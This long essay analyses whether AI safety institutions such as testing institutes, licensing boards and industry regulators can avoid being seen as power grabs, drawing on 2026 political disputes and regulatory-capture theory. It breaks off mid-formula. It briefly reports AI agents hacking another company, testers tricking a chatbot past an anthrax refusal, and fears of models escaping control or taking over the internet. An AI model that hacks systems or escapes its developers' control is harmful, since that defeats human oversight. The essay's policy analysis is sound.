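# Designing AI safety institutions that cannot plausibly be read as power grabs

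## The institutions and the accusation

An AI safety institution is a public, private or international body that sets rules for advanced AI, tests it, or can restrict it. Most such bodies deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because governments worry most that these models could escape their developers' control, break into computer networks, or help someone make a biological weapon. Britain set up a testing institute in 2023, and other countries followed. Politicians, companies and campaigners have since proposed many more bodies, some of which would have the power to keep a model off the market.

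Proposals for AI safety institutions often face the power-grab charge, the claim that a safety proposal serves to give its backers control, whatever its stated purpose. That control might be a market closed to rivals, a stronger state, or influence for a movement. The charge was common in 2026, especially during a public dispute that September over whether the United States needed AI regulation at all. Its strength depends a good deal on the kind of body proposed and its powers.

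### Four kinds of body

A government testing institute employs scientists to find out what a model can do, ideally before the public gets it. Britain's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts near Parliament Square trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and using a custom algorithm on it when it refused. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (the body's original name) justified creating the institute by arguing that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share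 their models and relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Under a licensing agency, developers have to wait for permission, as drug companies do with medicines regulators. For frontier AI, the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a detailed system of several licences. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down an unacceptably dangerous system. Data centres and cloud providers running above 10^17 calculations per second would need a licence for their computing power, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Firms building applications on a licensed model would also need a licence. The scheme reaches well past the handful of companies at the frontier, which gives a suspicious reader plenty of grounds to call it a power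 grab. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI seems to have been drafted with that danger in mind. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for showing models to the government before release, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause denying that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

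An industry can also run or fund a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a public supervisor. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the three companies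 have since begun planning this authority, modelled on FINRA.

The international scientific panel, which reviews evidence and reports on it, is the mildest of the four. The United Nations has one with 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 applicants. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The panel's job is to produce an annual report, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

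### What the body can make people do

These bodies can be ranked by their powers. The weakest, such as the UN panel, can only advise, and nobody has to act on what they publish.

At the next level up, a body sets standards for what counts as a proper test or a safe release. How much those standards matter depends on who adopts them. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute took a cautious step in this direction in October 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), they offered to help the industry work out good practice that might later inform formal standards, but added that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements". Others can still make a body's standards mandatory. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points to the international accounting rules, which a private board writes and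 more than 140 jurisdictions now require.

The next power is the power to demand information. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create similar national duties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would have to provide model cards (documents describing what a model does and where it fails) and incident reports, with duties that vary by company size.

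A company that reports on itself chooses its own words, though, and inspection by outsiders can remedy that. The FRONTIER Act includes independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, backs a more intrusive version, in which independent monitors work inside the AI companies and report the risks they find.

The strongest of these powers is to block a release or withdraw a model. A House bill of July 2026 would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia's (2026) report on the bill, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, uses the nickname "kill switch", which such powers tend to attract.

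The ladder ranks bodies by what they can compel, which may differ from the work their staff do. Testers at Britain's AISI do the work of inspectors, but only where a company lets them in. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Several of the gaps are powers on the ladder: the country has no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

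A government can also reach a high rung without a statute. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), call the June order "voluntary in form" but note that it creates classified benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI was promoting its own legislative blueprint, so "regularly" deserves some caution. But Gadinis mentions a case that fits ARI's claim, in which Anthropic held back its most capable model in April and widened access in July, after the federal government had signed off. If ARI is right, the United States already has the strongest power on the ladder, with no published rule for using it.

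Even the least powerful institutions can be accused of a power grab. When the UN General Assembly appointed its panel in February 2026, the United States forced a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American delegate called the panel and its companion forum a "significant overreach" and told the organisation not to try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The complaint is wrong as a description of the panel's powers, because the panel can do neither. It makes more sense as a worry about where such a body might lead, which is a different accusation from saying that its scientists want to run the AI industry.

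### Three claims in one

The power-grab charge bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

One accusation is that the backers' real motive is control and safety is a pretext. The relevant evidence is how they behave, especially what they are willing to give up.

Another claim is about effect, that the backers will gain control whether or not they intend to. If a rule is so expensive to follow that only incumbents, the companies already established in the market, can afford it, it will protect them even if the people who asked for it were sincerely worried about bioweapons. One can assess this claim by looking at compliance costs and market shares, without judging anyone's sincerity.

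The last is about future misuse, the claim that whoever controls the body later will abuse it. Gadinis makes this kind of argument about the United States. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so a new AI regulator would be led by an official whom the president could fire at will. His argument doesn't depend on the labs being greedy. He wants independent standards and audits, but objects to who would control the regulator.

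In practice people switch between the three. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from the rules proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The question is fair, but the answer bears directly on effect and only weakly on motive, since a company can profit from a rule it would have supported even at a loss. From the left, Noah's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) supports regulation but opposes having Anthropic and OpenAI design it. One could agree while believing both companies are completely sincere.

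The differences matter to a designer, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose the three biggest labs in a country campaign for a licensing board and, to show that they want nothing for themselves, ask that no one who has ever worked for them be allowed to sit on it. That is a reasonable but incomplete answer to doubts about their motives, since they might care more about a closed market than about seats. But the law also requires $30 million of testing for each new model. The labs can easily afford this, but a start-up with forty employees gives up, and the market closes anyway. The prime minister also appoints the board and can dismiss it at will, so a later prime minister could refuse a licence to a company whose chatbot criticises the government. Public funding for the tests would help the start-up but would not limit the prime minister's power over the board. Fixed terms for board members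 would limit that power, though the start-up would still need help with the cost of testing.

### Legitimacy and capture

An institution can be called "legitimate" because it has a right to rule, judged by moral or political standards (normative legitimacy), or because the people it affects believe it has that right (perceived legitimacy). The two senses are easily confused in this debate. The British MPs were making a normative claim when they wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. If that claim is true, it is true even if voters would prefer to leave the matter to scientists. Britain's delegate at the UN was speaking of something closer to perceived legitimacy when he said that trust in the panel's independence was essential to its legitimacy and to the wide use of its reports.

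A body can have either without the other. Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a plausible case of trust without much of a right to it. The companies issuing the securities paid for the ratings, an obvious conflict of interest, and public trust suffered only once the crisis came. The Council on Foreign Relations authors call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The UN panel may be a case of the reverse. It came out of an open call, its members disclose their interests, and 117 states voted for it, which is a respectable claim by most standards of fair procedure, and none of this persuaded Washington. (Someone who thinks that only national governments have any business in this area will dispute the example.)

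The panel also shows that perceived legitimacy depends on who is judging. An industry-funded American body might satisfy Congress, but the Council on Foreign Relations authors expect it to meet reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. They also doubt the public would trust it if it measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

An AI safety institution must avoid being a power grab and also convince people that it isn't one. If it only looked innocent, it would still be a power grab. Designers may be tempted to focus on perception, because that is what critics express and what pollsters can measure.

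Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards a special interest, usually the regulated industry. It can happen without bribery or a plot, even to a body whose founders did not want it.

Capture therefore overlaps most with the claim about effect. A president who turns a regulator against his critics is abusing it, but this isn't capture in the usual sense, and safeguards against one may do little to prevent the other. SCL, the British society for technology law, reported that a House of Lords committee had warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture as a few firms raced to dominate the market for large language models.

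### Power that somebody will hold

No design removes the underlying difficulty, because a body that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one, or a rival's. Taking away that power would weaken the accusation considerably, but the body could then do little when it matters most, which is when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The company would decide in such cases because, as the MPs noted, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action.

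In April 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable model from general release based on its own judgement that the model was too dangerous. That may well have been the right decision, but it had large public consequences, and the public had not chosen the people who made it and could not remove them. Without a safety institution, the power to make such decisions stays with the developer, or with whichever officials can pressure the developer in private.

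Whether a safety institution's power is limited and accountable matters more than whether it has power at all. Limits would include written criteria for blocking a model and a restriction on which models the institution can regulate. The institution is accountable if a court, a legislature or some other outsider can reverse a decision or remove the person who made it. By this test, a strong agency with published criteria and a right of appeal could be less of a threat than an informal understanding between a few companies and the White House.

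Sometimes, though, the accusation will be true. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, and The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three want a single body able to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. Their companies could gain from a costly barrier to entry. The executives may be asking for this body because they are frightened by their own technology, because they would like fewer competitors, or for both reasons. Even proof of a bad motive would not settle whether the danger is real, since a self-interested person can be right about a risk. It would, however, be a reason to put less trust in the proposal's details, such as who pays for the tests, who appoints the board, and which firms the rules would keep out.

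## Who makes the accusation and why

The power-grab charge comes from venture capitalists who want no AI regulator, left-wing columnists who want a strong one, and some people who are themselves worried about AI. They disagree about whether a company, a political party or the AI safety movement is seeking power. Much of the quarrel in 2025 and 2026 was about Anthropic, a leading developer that has also asked for rules more readily than most of its competitors.

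### Rules that shut out rivals

The most common version of the accusation is that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger to get rules their competitors cannot afford to follow. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that some AI executives wanted a government-protected cartel. He used the economists' phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe their alliance with people who were sincerely worried about AI. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Whether or not the argument is right, both men also had something to gain from it because they invest in AI start-ups.

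David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the same charge while serving as President Trump's "AI czar". On 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The background was SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard, and had backed a state law only because Congress had not produced one. He also argued that simple rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups.

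*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a longer argument between the two sides in August 2026. It began when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. In his own post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks answered that any agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans get their driving licences. He said new models would have to queue for approval,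 while China would not make its own companies wait.

Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He noted that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he granted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. This example refutes the claim that any regulation kills competition, but it is less useful for frontier AI, where only a few companies can afford the computing power and nobody yet knows how much compliance would add to their costs.

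Amodei's thresholds are a good answer to the simplest form of the charge, since they exempt start-ups below the line. But a start-up will cross the line and face the cost of complying just as it grows big enough to threaten Anthropic. Thresholds also do little for companies that are already large. The critics in Hallas's *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (2026) think the safety push would sideline American firms that favour open models, which anyone can download and run. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, names Meta as the competitor most exposed. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open models, and readers could soon judge from the text of an actual rule whether he meant it.

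Some critics find "capture" too mild a word. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business has no need to capture these regulations because it created them. Others extend the charge to people who don't run AI companies. In June 2026 Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, asked Congress to require audits of developers by independent expert bodies under government oversight. dossier.today's *The Federal AI Moat* called the sentence making this request "the whole game" and presented the proposal as Anthropic selling regulatory capture. Audits might well favour large companies no matter who proposes them, but that would tell us very little about why Ball and Buchanan wanted them.

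### The September 2026 dispute

A second, political version of the charge is that a party, or the state itself, is using fear of AI to gain control. Many American conservatives took it up within a few days in September 2026.

The public was already nervous. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 8 September a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Anthropic then published a report on criminals and state-backed groups who had used its models to design bombs and pathogens, as Barrett (2026) relates in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*

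On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators employee-level access, and he committed Anthropic to doing so at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Competitors who jointly decide to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei said that some of the coordination among companies would need government support.

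Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed him that weekend. The Associated Press's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Mollie Hemingway of The Federalist, a conservative magazine, said on Fox News on Sunday that Amodei runs an AI company, so if he believes what he says he can act on it himself. She then said that the six or seven top "AI oligarchs" were aligned with the Democratic Party and wanted to secure control for the period after Trump, so that they could censor opponents and keep competitors out for decades. *Mollie Hemingway: AI Hysteria is About 'Regulatory Capture' and Control* (LaChance, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

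Trump replied on Monday, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the country already had one, according to the Associated Press. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

David Strom's *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies* (2026) treated the push for AI regulation as an election tactic. Strom pointed out that Barack Obama wanted AI to be the top campaign issue and that Democratic leaders wanted to cancel a congressional recess to write AI laws. He saw a familiar "playbook", in which people stoke fear, enlarge the government and hand money and power to their friends. He also objected that the companies wanted an outside non-profit to become the industry's regulator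 in practice.

Sacks, who had by then left his White House job, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Erickson quoted him with approval at the end of the week and gave the best argument for the cartel reading, which is that the head of one of the two dominant firms was asking the government to help competitors discuss how fast each would move. The criticism also appeared in the liberal Washington Monthly, where Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they think there is a way to structure safety talks.

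The partisan part of the story is weaker. Democrats did make use of the essay. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said the same day that Trump seemed to have "nodded off again". But this doesn't show that the worry was invented, since politicians exploit real worries just as readily. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024, also responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Strom's own evidence is a little awkward for the theory, because he reproduces a post about a new venture, under Obama's former press secretary Jay Carney, to "rebuild bonds" between AI leaders and Democrats. Close allies would hardly need such a venture. The White House also later moved towards Amodei's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence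 had since advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The charge is better supported as a warning about the state, but the best evidence concerns the administration that was denouncing the conspiracy. According to an account published by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's flagship models were unavailable for 18 days, until the company agreed to work with officials on safety protocols and the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. The commerce secretary reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change". Hemingway fears what Democrats would do with power over AI after Trump. That is a reason to limit the power by law, and it applies equally to a president who says he is the guardrail.

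### A movement that gathers power

Some critics direct the accusation at AI safety campaigners rather than at the companies, although the two groups have ties. Richard Ngo, who shared the campaigners' worries, gave the most careful statement of this version in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he wrote while he was a researcher at OpenAI. He made three claims.

Ngo first claimed that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its reasons. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire and fund people who share its concerns, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo accepted that everyone who wants to get something done behaves this way to some extent. He thought the safety community did so more than most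 advocacy groups because it reasons from consequences, feels great urgency and focuses on elites.

He next claimed that people resist attempts to gain power. Outsiders cannot check motives, and arguments are often excuses made up afterwards, so people judge a policy by how it would change the balance of power. A well-meaning group should therefore expect the same backlash as a selfish one. Finally, he predicted that strategies that depend on gaining power would become riskier, because more people would fight over AI as its importance became obvious, including people who are very good at winning such fights.

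Ngo recommended that the movement put more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating. He also recommended caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent enough to cope with a confusing emergency. He later added that people who believe it is their job to *ensure* that things go well will try to control everyone who might spoil the plan, and that when this provokes resistance, they will become more worried and seek more control. He thought this last point might matter most in practice.

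Several readers objected that Ngo worked for OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any campaign group, and had not said so in the post. One wrote that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Ngo added a disclosure. These readers were more or less turning the power-grab charge on its author, and like most versions of the charge, theirs gave a reason for caution but didn't address the argument. Another reader asked how he knew that the safety community was more power-seeking than the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. He answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups, but nobody had measured this, and he admitted that he wasn't sure.

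The most useful objection for institutional design was that asking a government to restrain AI is different from seizing the power to do it yourself. A campaigner who persuades Congress to block dangerous models gains almost nothing personally. Ngo replied that most proposals for AI safety regulation would, openly or in effect, make AI safety people the judges of which models to allow. Both have a point, and who is right in a given case depends on who staffs and advises the regulator. If a new agency recruits mainly from the movement and takes its advice from groups with the same donors, the campaigners will have gained power through it. They would gain much less from an agency that had the same legal powers but recruited and took advice more widely.

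Erickson argued that the donors are the same. He wrote that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's resignation belong to people who run groups funded through a body that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another Anthropic investor, who has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. Sacks made a similar claim about METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

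These ties show that a network exists, but not that anyone arranged the resignation. A scholarship in 2022 is weak evidence about a decision in 2026. The complaint about METR is more serious, because an evaluator that shares funders or staff with the company it inspects has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is honest.

Ngo's forecast has held up rather well, since the struggle over AI did grow much fiercer, but his advice is harder to assess. A later review on the same page argued that he and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of party politics once voters cared about it. The events of September 2026 seem to support the reviewer. Amodei's essay set out a voluntary inspection scheme and asked for coordination, and within two days the president was calling the push for limits a conspiracy. More attention to legitimacy might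 have softened the reaction a little, but some opponents want AI to go faster and would have objected to any slowdown.

### Critics who want tougher rules

Critics on the left such as Noah want regulation but don't want the companies to design it. Their fear that talk of safety will produce weaker rules than the public needs is nearly the opposite of Sacks's.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in 2023 that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation, asking for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold. That left out everything it was already selling. So the threshold that Amodei presents as protection for small firms may also protect a big firm's existing products. Other writers on the left stress responsibility. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*,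 accuses the companies of trying to "launder responsibility" for tools they made. Barrett complains that executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent.

Yew and Judge (2025) give the most developed account of this kind in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They use the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways technology can reduce the burden of law on a company. It can help the company avoid an existing rule or change future ones. As an example of avoidance, they cite Google's response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. Google wanted the law to favour privacy-preserving techniques, including ones that train a model without gathering the data in one place, and argued that these techniques would make it difficult to give regulators direct access to datasets.

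Yew and Judge give safety testing as one example of changing the rules. Companies promise to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability, and the scientific look of the tests makes self-regulation seem adequate. The companies also describe the science as too young for firm laws. OpenAI called evaluation practices "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, while California was considering its safety bill SB 1047, Amodei used the same idea to argue against legislating too prescriptively too early. Yew and Judge compare the effect to backburning, in which firefighters set a small controlled fire to stop a large one.

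They criticize what the practice does for a company without saying that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying, so their claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. That is an advantage over most versions of the charge, but the same claim could be made about nearly any voluntary safety measure, because it might reduce the pressure for a law. Such a measure might also make a law possible, since a legislature can't require a test that nobody has invented. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how far AI may improve itself. One could read that as proof that the earlier argument was about timing, or as a company putting forward its own draft before others did.

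Anthropic also has critics within the safety camp. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked draft of a federal bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden state laws. He considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and thinks things look grim for everyone if AI safety problems are well beyond what the company's approach can solve.

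### From benefit to motive

Most of these accusers infer motives from who would gain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that we should be sceptical of Amodei's motives because he has a large stake in AI and the regulation he wants would probably entrench his company. This is a good reason for scepticism, but it is much weaker as proof of self-interest. A firm that sincerely believes in a safety test would also gain from it, because it has probably built the test already and can pass it more cheaply than its rivals.

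Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nine in ten cynical executives would back rules that favour their own company, and that six in ten sincere ones would too. Someone who thinks an executive is 50 per cent likely to be cynical, and then sees him back such a rule, should raise that estimate to 60 per cent. His support is useful evidence, but well short of proof. Better evidence would be something that cynical and sincere executives do at very different rates.

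If someone was worried about AI before there was any money in worrying, greed is a poor explanation for the worry. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented the danger to sell regulation. But that history doesn't show whether a particular clause in a 2026 bill is there for safety or for advantage.

To judge whether an AI company cares mainly about safety, one would want to see how it lobbies when it dislikes a rule. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* draws a comparison with European oil producers, some of which published fairly plausible plans to move into renewables before the 2021 climate talks. Even the greener ones kept lobbying against laws they disliked. One test for an AI company would be an amendment that keeps a rule's safety benefit but removes its competitive benefit,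 for example by having the largest developers pay for everyone's tests. A company that cares mainly about safety should accept it, perhaps reluctantly.

Accusers should also say beforehand what evidence would count against their accusation. They have not done this for liability, the duty to pay for harm that one's product causes. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner lists Anthropic's support for legislation that adds liability costs as evidence that it is trying to shut out competitors. Erickson draws a similar conclusion from Amodei's silence about product liability, because liability would cost Anthropic money while audits are a fixed expense that a large firm easily absorbs. These are different writers, and each argument is reasonable alone. But if supporting liability and failing to mention it both point to capture, then liability cannot help us decide whether the accusation is true.

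Hemingway's challenge, that Amodei should simply slow down his own company, is a less decisive test of sincerity than it sounds, because both a cynical and a sincere person could refuse to go first. A cynic will point out that Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a sincere person who expected a more careless rival to take the lead would also want everyone to slow down together. Smaller unilateral steps are better evidence, and Anthropic did open itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compares these evaluators, have an effect only because the state can impose serious penalties. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

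Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account, but it is more credible because Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of the company, agrees that it sometimes does things he appreciates "at substantial cost". Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is evidence on the other side, since such a promise matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic seems to me to be motivated by both sincere fear and ordinary commercial interest, so "pretext" is a poor description of its case for regulation, though we can't infer from these motives what effect the rules would have.

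Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, thinks the focus on AI executives' characters suits them because it distracts the public from discussing how to regulate their companies. She is right that a legislature can judge most of a bill without knowing what its backers feel. Motive still matters for the parts that outsiders can't easily check, such as whether a technical threshold is set where the danger begins or just above the level of the company's own products.

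The charge also doesn't depend on thinking that AI is safe. Hemingway said on air that it was "totally legitimate" to be concerned about AI and that she was concerned herself. Strom thinks extinction is very unlikely but finds a "kernel of truth" in the warnings, and would make the companies liable for harm. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's fear is genuine. Even Sacks, in his quarrel with Amodei, assumes that the technology is powerful. He wrote that Amodei thinks it is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". More evidence of danger will not answer the objections of people like these, and may make them more suspicious, because it matters more who controls a technology when it is more dangerous.

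## How regulators come to serve industry

Andreessen and Sacks are drawing on an economic theory more than fifty years old when they accuse AI companies of wanting regulation. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that most regulation exists because an industry wanted it, and works mainly to that industry's advantage. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people have linked the two ever since.

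### Why an industry would want rules

Unlike a company, a government can lawfully take people's money or forbid them to do business. Stigler thought an industry might want to use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its products, or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners benefited from import quotas, which cost the public $5 billion a year or more, rather than from cash subsidies.

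Voters put up with this because the benefits go to a few firms and the costs are spread over many people. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $2 a year and earns five companies $30 million each. Households lose $200 million and the companies gain $150 million, so the country is $50 million worse off. But no household will spend an afternoon reading a bill to save $2, while each company could sensibly spend several million dollars on lobbyists. A politician who refuses the companies therefore angers all five and gains very little support from voters.

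Stigler's best example is one industry using the law against another. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways mostly made long hauls, and where the roads were good. These factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter of it for six-wheel trucks.

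Stigler's other evidence was weaker. He tried to predict when states would begin licensing barbers, dentists and other occupations, but admitted that the results were not robust. An admiring ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary still says that Stigler "overclaims", starting with his line about whom regulation benefits. He didn't think that regulation always favours the biggest firms. The smallest refiners got import quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8 per cent, because small firms have political influence too. That influence may partly explain the exemptions for start-ups in AI bills.

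Stigler's reasoning implies that AI safety rules should come out too weak, not too strict. A safety rule puts its costs on a handful of developers and spreads its benefits over everyone who might otherwise be harmed, so the developers should fight harder than the public.

### Sincere allies

A company that asks for protection from competitors gets little sympathy, so it helps to have allies who want the same rules for better reasons. Bruce Yandle described how this works in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had joined a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew quite a bit, and some industry representatives he met feared he would get rid of costly rules.

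Yandle named his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they get more business when legal sellers have to close. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public for supporting the laws.

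Regulators also have interests of their own. Yandle thought they preferred simple, uniform rules because these are easier to enforce, leave fewer chances for mistakes, and look fair. His example was petrochemical plants, which had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a single target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for less money. An AI rule that required the same tests of every model, however weak, would deserve suspicion for similar reasons.

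In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". My main worry is that it fits too easily. Almost any law has some supporters who believe in it and others who profit from it, and a Sunday closing law that bootleggers support might still reduce drunkenness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's softer version of Stigler's theory, in which a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition. America's banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works more easily than small ones can, but few people would conclude that medicines shouldn't be tested.

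### The price of an honest report

Stigler and Yandle explain why a company would want a friendly regulator, but not why an official would go along. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), the working paper behind their 1991 article, models this mathematically, with a company, an agency that inspects it, and a legislature that relies on the agency for information. The agency sometimes discovers a fact that would cost the company money. It cannot invent evidence, but it can say that it found nothing, and the company would like to pay it to do so.

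Let Δ be what the company gains if the agency conceals the fact. Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone, because bribes risk prison and other favours may be worth less to the official than they cost the company. Let k be the share of Δ that can reach the official as something he values. He will report honestly if

reward for honesty ≥ k × Δ

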